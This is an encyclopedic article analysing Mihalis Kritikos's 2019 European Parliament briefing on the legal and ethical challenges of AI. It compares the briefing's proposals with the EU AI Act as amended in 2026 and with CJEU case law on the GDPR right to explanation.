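# The European Parliament briefing "Artificial intelligence ante portas: Legal and ethical reflections" (2019)

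## The briefing, its origins and its main argument

*Artificial intelligence ante portas* is a seven-page briefing by Mihalis Kritikos, a lawyer who specialises in technology, on the legal and ethical problems that artificial intelligence (AI) raises in Europe. The European Parliament's research service published it in March 2019 as document PE 634.427. "Ante portas" is Latin for "at the gates" and alludes to Hannibal's advance on Rome. Kritikos argues that AI strains some basic ideas of European law and that the EU needs a comprehensive regulatory response. The EU had no general law on AI until it adopted the AI Act in 2024.

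Kritikos wrote the briefing as non-binding background material for the Parliament's members and staff. Under its disclaimer, he alone is responsible for the content, and nothing in it represents an official position of the Parliament. It is therefore evidence of what one adviser presented to members in 2019, not of what they believed or voted for.

### STOA, EPRS and the author

The briefing comes from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department, and STOA, a panel of members of the Parliament who commission studies of new technologies. The Scientific Foresight Unit, a part of EPRS, works for the panel. STOA dates from 1987 (STOA, 2014). By 2019 it was called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, but it had kept the initials of an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment.

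The panel has drawn its members from more of the Parliament's committees over time. An enlargement in 2015 brought it to 24 members from eight committees, according to Kuljanic and McCormack (2016). By January 2021 it had 27 members, according to STOA's *AI Repository* (2021): a vice-president of the Parliament and 26 members from eleven committees. According to the same source, the panel decides which projects to run, and one or more of its members oversee each project.

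Kritikos was the unit's adviser on law and ethics. According to a biography from IHU, the International Hellenic University, he produced more than 50 publications in those years and helped draft more than 15 of the Parliament's reports and resolutions, on AI and robots among other subjects. He later moved to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In September 2024, ELIAMEP's *Mihalis Kritikos undertakes the coordination of the European Group on Ethics* (2024) announced his appointment as secretary of the group that advises the Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies.

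The briefing is in the same folder on the Parliament's website as the papers of a seminar held on 19 March 2019 with churches and philosophical organisations, a kind of dialogue that the EU treaties provide for. The seminar programme, *Artificial Intelligence* (European Parliament, 2019), lists a Vatican bishop, the British Chief Rabbi, the chair of the German Ethics Council and several humanists. In *Setting the Scene*, the slides that opened the first panel, Prainsack (2019) described AI techniques as made up of "material technologies and human practices". This description is more down-to-earth than Kritikos's text, which describes autonomous machines.

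A day later STOA and the Parliament's civil liberties committee held a workshop on AI and human rights. In *Is artificial intelligence a human rights issue?*, Kritikos (2019) announced the workshop and asked whether the field needed binding norms instead of soft law, such as guidelines and codes without legal force. Kritikos (2019) reported in *Does artificial intelligence threaten human rights?* that the panellists favoured binding norms for AI-based decisions. A shared folder and a close date are weak evidence that he wrote the briefing for either the seminar or the workshop, since neither the seminar programme nor the workshop announcement mentions it. STOA also published two companion briefings that month, one on how AI works and one on why it matters.

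### The argument

Kritikos starts from the premise that the rule of law traditionally rests on predictability and on the duty to compensate for an unlawful injury. Both require a person who can be held responsible. In a claim about a failed brake, for example, a court asks who made the brake or neglected to service it, and whether that person could have foreseen the failure.

AI upsets this, on his account, because a system may operate independently of its maker and operator, change as it learns from experience, and be too opaque for anyone to inspect. If a company sells a machine that later learns something harmful from its surroundings, neither the company nor the user may have foreseen the harm, and the injured person may be unable to show how it came about. Such cases strain the ideas of legal personality, individual agency and responsibility, which lawyers use to connect an injury to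 a responsible party.

Kritikos adds that how far the law must change depends on technical progress and commercial uptake, and that "more powerful AI may even require a fundamental paradigm switch". He does not claim that the AI of 2019 already required a new legal order, and he does not specify how capable AI would have to be to require one.

The argument is weakest on autonomy. Kritikos describes no case in which a system's learning led it to cause an injury that existing law could not handle, and his safety-critical examples, clinical decision support and autonomous driving, are uses that he expects "soon". He quotes experts who saw in the idea of legal personality for robots "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". That objection also weakens his own premise, since machines less capable than people imagine put less strain on the law. Elsewhere he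 writes of "the advent of strong AI" without defining the term, which usually means a machine with general, human-like intelligence. It is hard to tell whether he is describing systems that already existed or future possibilities.

The briefing's argument about opacity is stronger because it doesn't depend on any forecast. A model that scores loan applicants can be opaque to them without having general intelligence.

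The briefing then covers, in order, the general legal challenges, the definition of AI, accountability, liability, data protection and privacy, safety and security, social and ethical challenges, EU initiatives, and concluding remarks. The range is very wide for such a short text. Kritikos's discussion of safety alone includes the hacking of implanted devices, disinformation campaigns, and accidents among people who work beside machines.

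He often asks questions where a reader might expect answers. The text contains twelve direct questions, seven of them in one paragraph of the opening legal section. There he asks whether the law is the right instrument against bias, and whether lawmakers should apply the precautionary principle, which favours restraint while risks are uncertain, or allow experiments in regulatory "sandboxes", where firms can test products under supervision. Another question is how the law should classify AI. The last four concern liability, ending with whether anyone can sue an algorithm for malpractice.

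Kritikos answers some of these questions later in the briefing. In the concluding remarks he calls legal experimentation "more than necessary", so he favours trying sandboxes. He leaves open whether bias is a legal or a cultural matter. Because there was no agreed definition of AI, he suggests a broad one that does not depend on a particular technology and uses criteria such as a system's function and level of autonomy. If that fails, he proposes that legislators use flexible tools: delegated acts, through which the Commission can adjust details of a law without reopening it; sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date; and experimental legislation.

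The concluding remarks are much more prescriptive than the rest of the briefing. Kritikos wants developers to retain "uninterrupted human control" over AI systems, and he suggests that audits and assessments of an algorithm's likely effects may need to become a legal duty. He also recommends ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a technology as engineers design it. He raises possible new principles, including a right not to be measured and, with care robots in mind, a right to meaningful human contact.

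### From the 2016 study to the robotics resolution

The Parliament had already worked on much of this. In 2016 STOA ran a foresight study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, its term for networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had requested the study to supply evidence to a working group on robotics led by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. *How will robots change our lives?* (Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the study's three phases. First, technical experts described trends in fields such as healthcare, farming, transport and security. The team then wrote scenarios reaching to 2050 to find out what might worry the public. The last phase, "legal backcasting", worked backwards from those scenarios to identify laws that might need revision.

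That last phase produced a separate policy briefing, *Legal and ethical reflections concerning robotics*, whose title the 2019 subtitle closely echoes. The 2016 briefing listed the likely issues, the committees concerned and the legislation to revisit in seven policy areas, but left open whether the remedy should be new EU law, national law or soft law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's summary (2016). By 2019, however, Kritikos, an editor of the earlier study, called a comprehensive response essential.

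The working group's debates fed into a report by Delvaux, and the full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself, but the treaties let it ask the Commission to do so through a legislative-initiative resolution. This one asked for a directive on civil law rules for robotics but did not itself make law.

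The resolution is long and sometimes literary. Its first recital mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and a later one applies Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to designers, producers and operators, on the ground that nobody can convert them into machine code. The practical requests were these:

- a common EU definition of smart robots, which would have to have at least some physical form;
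- a register of advanced robots, where necessary;
- study of a possible European agency for robotics and AI;
- new liability rules, with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund among the options, and electronic personality for the most sophisticated robots as a long-run possibility.

The members chose to begin with liability. They also addressed driverless cars, drones, surgical and care robots, and jobs.

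The resolution's annexed charter on ethics has four parts. According to Recital W, the Scientific Foresight Unit, Kritikos's own unit, helped to draw it up. A voluntary code for robotics engineers adopts four principles familiar from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits fairly. Under a second code, research ethics committees should be independent, competent and open to scrutiny. The "licence" for designers lists duties such as fitting obvious kill switches, making a robot's decision steps traceable and obtaining an ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment. The "licence" for users includes a rule against turning a robot into a weapon.

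In 2019 Kritikos recommended this charter as a governance model for AI. He also reused the resolution's wording, at times with small changes.

| Robotics resolution, 2017 | Briefing, 2019 |
|---|---|
| "learn from their own variable experience and interact with their environment" (recital AI) | "learn from their own variable experience and interaction with their environment" |
| "guiding ethical framework for the development, design, production, use and modification of robots" (paragraph 11) | "guiding ethical framework for the development, design, production and use of algorithms" |

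The briefing repeats more than these two passages. It copies word for word paragraph 12's demand that engineers always be able to translate an AI system's computations into "a form comprehensible by humans", along with most of the proposal for a "black box" that records a robot's decisions. It also lists the values in paragraph 13, from human dignity to data protection, in the same order. Kritikos links to the Parliament's robotics texts on the pages with these later passages but doesn't put the copied text in quotation marks.

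Advisory papers often reuse text in this way, and members may well have welcomed language they had already approved. However, the briefing's agreement with the resolution is not independent support for it, since Kritikos's unit helped with the charter he later recommended. Recital W credits the unit with help on the charter only, so it is unclear who first wrote the identical sentences elsewhere.

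The change from "robots" to "algorithms" also obscures the fact that the 2017 text was about machines with bodies. A duty to make a robot's last action reversible, or a user's duty to switch off its camera during intimate procedures, has no obvious counterpart for software that ranks job applicants. According to the charter, its code should not replace the need to tackle the major legal challenges. Kritikos does not identify which clauses would apply to algorithms.

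### The "regulatory void"

Kritikos opens his survey of EU policy by saying that the rise of AI in Europe "has so far occurred in a regulatory void". In the concluding remarks he calls this a "regulatory and ethical vacuum". His own examples show that the claim is wrong if read literally. Two pages earlier he cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which requires that people receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. On the same page as the claim of a void, he describes the EU's rules on trading algorithms as its most advanced completed regulation on AI. He notes that since January 2018 the financial-markets law known as MiFID 2 has required investment firms to give details of the algorithms that take investment decisions and execute trades.

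The Parliament had been more careful in 2017. Members noted that no legal provisions applied specifically to robotics, but that existing legal regimes "can be readily applied", with some aspects needing separate attention. They accepted that ordinary product liability rules covered damage caused by robots and AI, but argued that those rules would fall short once robots could learn and act unpredictably. It is much easier to defend the claim that the law has this gap than the claim that there is a legal void.

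In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and make recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). When Kritikos wrote the briefing, only the group's draft guidelines of December 2018 were available, and he lists their ten requirements. The final version came out on 8 April 2019, a few weeks after the briefing. It has seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, and calls for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust (Ó Fathaigh 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

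The final guidelines added "lawful" to the draft. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* noted that they also covered existing legislation more fully, including the GDPR and the product liability rules. The online summary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the experts' statement that AI systems "do not operate in a lawless world". Kritikos wrote the briefing before the final guidelines existed, so he could not have cited them, but he could have cited the laws they list, such as the 1985 Product Liability Directive.

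The briefing's next two sentences support a fairer reading. It states that very few legal initiatives viewed AI "in a holistic manner" and that no horizontal rule, meaning one that applies across all sectors, addressed the particular challenges of AI. That was true in March 2019, when general laws already covered many uses of AI but none dealt specifically with it.

The EU policies Kritikos lists support the narrower claim, because almost none of them are legally binding. In April 2018, 25 countries signed a declaration to cooperate on AI. The Commission issued a strategy that combined investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an "appropriate ethical and legal framework", and in December 2018 it added a plan to coordinate national policies. In February 2019 the Parliament passed a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics that asked for ethics by design. The Commission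 had also promised guidance on interpreting the Product Liability Directive, and Kritikos expected it by mid-2019.

The briefing gets two dates wrong. Kritikos dates the Commission's strategy to 25 May 2018 in the main text but to 25 April in the reference list. The April date is correct, and also appears in his own workshop announcement and in Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*. The reference list also dates the robotics resolution to 27 January 2017, but the Parliament adopted it on 16 February, the date given in the main text.

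## The call for comprehensive AI rules and the AI Act that followed

Kritikos offers a series of recommendations, not a draft law. They include human control, audits, impact assessments, common standards for courts that use AI, and new collective rights over data, such as a right to refuse profiling. He also wants the response to deal with emotional attachment between people and robots. Elsewhere he calls "algorithmic literacy" an essential part of any attempt to regulate algorithmic decisions.

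Because lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop, he suggests that the EU also use soft law, such as technology assessments and "real-time ethics audits", to anticipate or even shape technical trends. He does not explain who would carry out these audits or what would happen after a bad result. The briefing contains no penalties, and the only supervisors in it are the national ethics bodies that the Parliament had recommended in February 2019.

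The programme is inconsistent about whether new law is necessary. Kritikos calls a "comprehensive regulatory response essential", but later on the same page asks legislators to "evaluate carefully whether there is a need for specific regulation" of decisions made with AI. These statements are compatible if a comprehensive response could consist of soft law and changes to existing statutes, without a dedicated AI law. That reading does not resolve the inconsistency over the right of appeal. He first lists it among the rights that the EU needs to introduce, then asks whether legislators should introduce it at all. Such caution is normal in a parliamentary adviser, but here it leaves members without a recommendation on one of his most practical points.

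### From White Paper to amended law

In 2019 the EU had no general law on AI, and it took five years to pass one. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper for consultation, in which it favoured binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI and voluntary labels for the rest. On 20 October 2020 the Parliament adopted a legislative-initiative resolution on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies (2020/2012(INL)). Its annex contained a complete draft regulation, which the briefing did not have. Under the draft, high-risk technologies would have to allow full human oversight at any time, national authorities would supervise them, and companies could apply for a European certificate of ethical compliance.

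The Commission's own proposal followed on 21 April 2021. It looked more like a product safety law, with duties that increased with the risk, and had no ethics certificate. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, amended it heavily, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, the law has four levels of risk. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, only if they meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which has no specific duties.

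On 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed to amend it in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Sources give different dates for the adoption of the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that EPRS keeps up to date, gives 29 May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, gives 16 June for the Parliament's position, 29 June for the Council's decision and 8 July for the signature. The regulation took effect three days after publication.

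It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. These were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would set out how to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested those standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Kritikos had worried about the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. In this case, the law also moved faster than the standards meant to support it.

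By December 2026, the following rules apply:

- the bans in Article 5, eight of them since February 2025 and a ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026;
- the rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025;
- most transparency duties, since August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for older generative systems to start marking their output as artificial.

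The core duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sold the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not change the design significantly. Providers and users of such systems in public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

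Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and is right that most of those demands survive. But the new ban is more than cosmetic, and so is a change to the rules for machinery that matters for the briefing's discussion of safety.

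### What counts as AI

Any law on AI has to define which systems it covers. Kritikos found the existing definitions "either too inclusive or too sector-specific" and feared that the confusion would delay binding rules. A definition that covers all automated calculation would bring a payroll program under the law, while one written for driverless cars would miss a model that scores loan applicants. He therefore preferred a technology-neutral definition based on autonomy and function, with delegated acts and sunset clauses as the fallback.

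The 2021 proposal was closer to the fallback. It defined AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex, which ranged from machine learning to statistical methods, and it let the Commission update the annex by delegated act. The Parliament and the Council dropped the list. The final definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It names no techniques, so the law ended up close to the option that Kritikos preferred. It also closely follows the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the OECD's definition is more likely to have been the model than the briefing.

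Autonomy matters less in this definition than he expected. "Varying levels" includes systems with very little of it, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. Inference is largely what separates AI from ordinary software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements and direct readers to a system's architecture and functionality. They also rule out any exhaustive list of what is inside or outside the law. The definition is broad enough to last, but a company with a borderline product has to work through the elements itself.

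Kritikos had put both technical features and function into the definition. The AI Act uses technical features to decide whether it applies at all, and mostly uses a system's purpose to decide which duties follow. For example, a spam filter and a program that sorts job applications may use the same technique, and both are AI systems, but only the second is high-risk.

The AI Act also retains delegated acts, which let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it can do so only in areas that the annex already covers and only where the systems endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The Parliament or the Council can block such a change within three months, or six if either extends the deadline, and either can revoke the Commission's power altogether.

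The Commission's power under Article 7 also slightly resembles a sunset clause. It lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A true sunset clause would end the Act itself unless it was renewed, but here only the Commission's power can lapse. Because Article 7 has been postponed until December 2027, only about 20 months of the first five years will be left when the Commission can first use this power.

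The list of techniques has since returned for a more limited purpose. A 2026 EU regulation adds an annex of codes for types of AI, including symbolic AI and expert systems, so that authorities can record which bodies are competent to assess which systems. The Commission can update this list by delegated act, much as the 2021 proposal would have let it update the definition of AI.

### The proposals and the law compared

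The table sets five of the briefing's concerns beside the Act as it stands after the 2026 amendment.

| Briefing, 2019 | AI Act, as amended | Start |
|---|---|---|
| "Uninterrupted human control" over AI systems | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Impact assessments before use, and audits | Article 27: some users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights | December 2027 |
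| Legal experimentation, such as sandboxes | Article 57: every member state must have at least one sandbox, alone or with others | August 2027 |
| Concern about social scoring | Article 5: ban | February 2025 |
| Concern about micro-targeting and the exploitation of vulnerabilities | Article 5: ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation | February 2025 |

The Act requires less human control than Kritikos called for. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider, which supplies the system, must make this possible for the deployer, which uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard its output and halt it, and must stay aware of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily. For remote biometric identification, such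 as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

None of this amounts to uninterrupted control, which is probably for the better. Kritikos worries about systems that operate independently of their makers and operators, but controlling such a system without interruption would probably remove the benefit of automation. Engineers can at least implement a right to intervene, for example with a stop button, but that does not ensure that a tired employee who reviews hundreds of recommendations a day will use it.

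The law now requires impact assessments, but from fewer organisations than he had in mind. Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The 2021 proposal did not include this duty; the Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers may refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment they already make under the GDPR. The amendment also requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, to supply a questionnaire. These changes will save work, but a questionnaire also makes it easier to treat the assessment as a form to fill in.

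The AI Act did less to meet the call for audits. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it, but in most Annex III cases they check this themselves. According to the European Union, outside assessment bodies have a role under that annex only for biometric systems. An employer who buys recruitment software will therefore usually depend on the seller's assessment.

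The sandboxes also differ from what the briefing describes. Kritikos wanted legal experiments to test "new forms of accountability and liability", whereas Article 57 lets companies develop and test innovative systems for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The results may well inform later rules, but the sandboxes are mainly meant to help products reach the market. The amendment postponed the deadline for setting up the sandboxes by a year, to August 2027, and allowed the AI Office to run one for the whole EU.

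### Bias, manipulation and safety

The AI Act's bans go further than anything in the briefing. Kritikos mentions social scoring once, alongside filter bubbles and the affordability of AI services, and does not propose banning it. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned it only for public authorities. The final Act extends the ban to private companies where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to harm in a setting unrelated to the one where the data was collected.

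He writes that AI threatens people's right to form their own opinions, because companies can use data to sort people, find their individual weaknesses and exploit them. Article 5 of the AI Act covers only part of this. It bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the exploitation of weaknesses that stem from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An advertiser who exploits someone's loneliness and habit of shopping at night may stay within the law. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that uses of AI must be assessed case by case under Article 5, so the limits will depend a good deal on enforcement.

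Kritikos warns that automated decisions in banking and criminal justice can amplify racial and gender prejudice. The Act responds by banning some predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime, classifying credit scoring as high-risk, and setting quality criteria for the data that developers use to train high-risk systems. Kritikos also wants companies to collect as little data as possible, but a bank that knows nothing about its applicants' ethnicity will struggle to find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority. The Act exposes this conflict, which the briefing does not discuss.

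The EU relaxed the data rules through the new Article 4a, which exceptionally allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, even for systems that are not high-risk. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must restrict access, not share the data with other parties, and delete them afterwards. Nobody has to look for bias in this way except under the existing duties for high-risk systems.

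The briefing and the Act are closest on safety. Kritikos recommends product safety rules with minimum standards and protection against tampering with data, and the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. He also asks whether the EU should regulate AI as a technology or product by product. The Act originally combined the two approaches, but the 2026 amendment moves machinery towards product-by-product regulation. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machines, to apply by August 2028. One of his examples, accidents among people who work close to machines, will therefore fall mostly under that law rather than the AI Act.

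### Proposals without a counterpart, and rules he did not foresee

Several of his ideas have no equivalent in the Act. It has no licences for designers or users like those in the 2017 charter, no right to meaningful human contact and no right not to be measured. Some of its bans limit particular kinds of measurement, including emotion recognition at work and in schools and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, but they bind companies and authorities and do not give people a general right to refuse. The Act also has nothing specific on emotional attachment to machines. It includes ethics by design in a narrower form, as engineering duties for high-risk systems.

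The 2024 text of the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. An amendment has since weakened this duty, so that they must only "take measures to support" AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Both versions cover people who work with AI, whereas Kritikos was thinking mainly of people subject to its decisions.

The briefing's largest gap is the general-purpose model, a single model that other companies can build into thousands of products. Kritikos writes throughout about applications with a recognisable purpose, such as a care robot or a trading algorithm. The Commission's 2021 proposal also had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. Providers must now document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright.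 Those with the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The AI Office enforces these rules. Kritikos does not foresee such a central regulator, or fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice.

These rules also rely on soft law, as he had recommended. A code of practice helps providers of general-purpose models show that they comply. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

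### Evidence of influence

The clearest link between the briefing and the AI Act is through the Parliament. Recital 8 of the Act refers to ethical principles that the Parliament had specifically requested, and its footnote cites the resolution of October 2020. The preamble of that resolution appears to list the briefing among several STOA papers that members took into account, though this needs to be checked against the Official Journal before anyone relies on it. Even if the listing is correct, it shows only that the resolution's drafters knew of the briefing, because such preambles are long and do not connect a document to any particular clause.

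The briefing's influence on the Commission is harder to trace, and it is unclear whether the impact assessment behind the 2021 proposal drew on it at all. EPRS, which published the briefing, begins its own short history of the Act with the Commission's proposal and does not mention the paper.

Similar wording in the briefing and the AI Act would be weak evidence that the briefing influenced the Act. Kritikos took much of his programme from the Parliament's 2017 resolution and reported the expert group's draft guidelines at length. The Commission and the Parliament also had both documents when they wrote their own texts, so a shared source would explain any resemblance on human oversight or robustness at least as well as the briefing's influence would.

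## Explaining automated decisions

A person may have no way to find out why an opaque system refused them a loan. Kritikos first notes that companies that develop algorithms can keep their methods confidential as trade secrets because the details are commercially valuable. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn how they use personal data.

Kritikos doubts that publishing a system's code would be enough to explain its decisions. Published code does not show whether a company used it for a particular decision, or whether it "'behaved' as it was initially programmed". For example, a bank could publish one version of its scoring program and run another. Kritikos therefore prefers explainability, meaning an account of how a system turns inputs into outputs, what it assumes and how its developers used their training data. A right to explanation would let people demand the reasoning behind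 decisions about them.

He also wants audits of the source code and the "black box" recorder proposed in the 2017 robotics resolution. Both matter more to his argument than he acknowledges, because his objection to published code applies equally to explanations. A company can describe one method and use another, and the person who receives the description cannot tell unless someone compares it with a record of what the system did.

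Kritikos raises two more concerns in his section on data protection. First, AI can make supposedly anonymous data sensitive again by identifying the people they describe. If a hospital removes the names from its records, for example, a system may still identify patients by matching their ages, postcodes and appointment dates with other data. Second, AI developers want as much data as possible, but under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation they may use only what they need for their purpose. Kritikos supports the principle but does not explain how a developer should decide how much data is enough.

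### The disputed right in the GDPR

Kritikos lists "the right to obtain an explanation of a decision based on automated processing" among the rules that data policies must already follow. Three pages later, he includes a right of explanation among "new collective rights" that "need to be introduced". The word "collective" might explain the difference, since the GDPR mostly gives rights to individuals, but he does not say which groups would hold the new rights or how they would use them.

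Each statement was defensible in March 2019, because the GDPR spreads the subject over several provisions.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Companies must tell people about automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 15 | People can request the same information themselves |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents |
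| Recital 71 | Safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

When a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 also lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Only the recital mentions an explanation, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded that the right did not exist. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do in advance, from explaining why the system reached a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR required only the first. Legislators had considered including an explanation among the binding safeguards but left it in the recital.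 Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data, usually before any decision has been made, and Article 15 uses the same wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences".

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information must be meaningful to its recipient, who usually has no technical training. It must at least enable that person to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works in general is so easy to separate from explaining a particular decision, since someone who knows how a predictable system works and what data went into it can work out why it produced a given result.

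Wachter and colleagues had the better argument from the drafting history, but Selbst and Powles had the better one from the law's purpose, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The EU's highest court had not settled the question when Kritikos wrote, so he could reasonably have taken either side, but he should have told members of the Parliament that the question was disputed.

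### When a credit score is a decision

The first of two important cases had already begun in October 2018, when a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse about SCHUFA, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

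If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain how the score was calculated. The lender, not SCHUFA, would have been the decision-maker, and it generally would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

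This interpretation makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. However, the CJEU did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that treats the score as one of several factors, and often departs from it, may fall outside the ruling. Applicants cannot easily tell whether their lender does this, because it depends on how the lender has treated thousands of other people.

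The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if nobody objects, unless one of the exceptions applies. It left the German court to decide whether German law on credit scoring provided a valid exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the German provision covered the use of scores but not their calculation.

### A refused phone contract

The second case shows how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret.

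Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019, when Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that it had infringed the GDPR. The company had told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand her score. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act. It considered the company's information sufficient, even though Dun & Bradstreet had supplied nothing new since the ruling.

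CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to list the scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the result.

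There was good reason to check, because the information the company had given CK indicated very good credit standing, while the actual profile had led to her being treated as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Kritikos had identified a similar problem with published code, which is that a company's account of its system may not match the system it used.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU answered the Austrian court's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. This largely settles the academic dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. Like them, the CJEU reasoned from the right's purpose, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. It used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so the right rests on a binding provision.

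The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not use either. A company also cannot refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated. The Austrian court had in effect asked whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation, and the CJEU left the word "exhaustive" out of its answer.

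The briefing suggested a more practical form of explanation: telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company might say that an applicant would have passed with two fewer missed payments. This gives the applicant something to correct or dispute and reveals little of the formula. Lawyers and computer scientists call it a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, recommended the method with Chris Russell in 2017.

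If the Austrian court confirms that CK's actual profile differed from the result she received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the discrepancy and how it arrived at the actual profile. She can obtain the profile itself through her ordinary right of access to her data.

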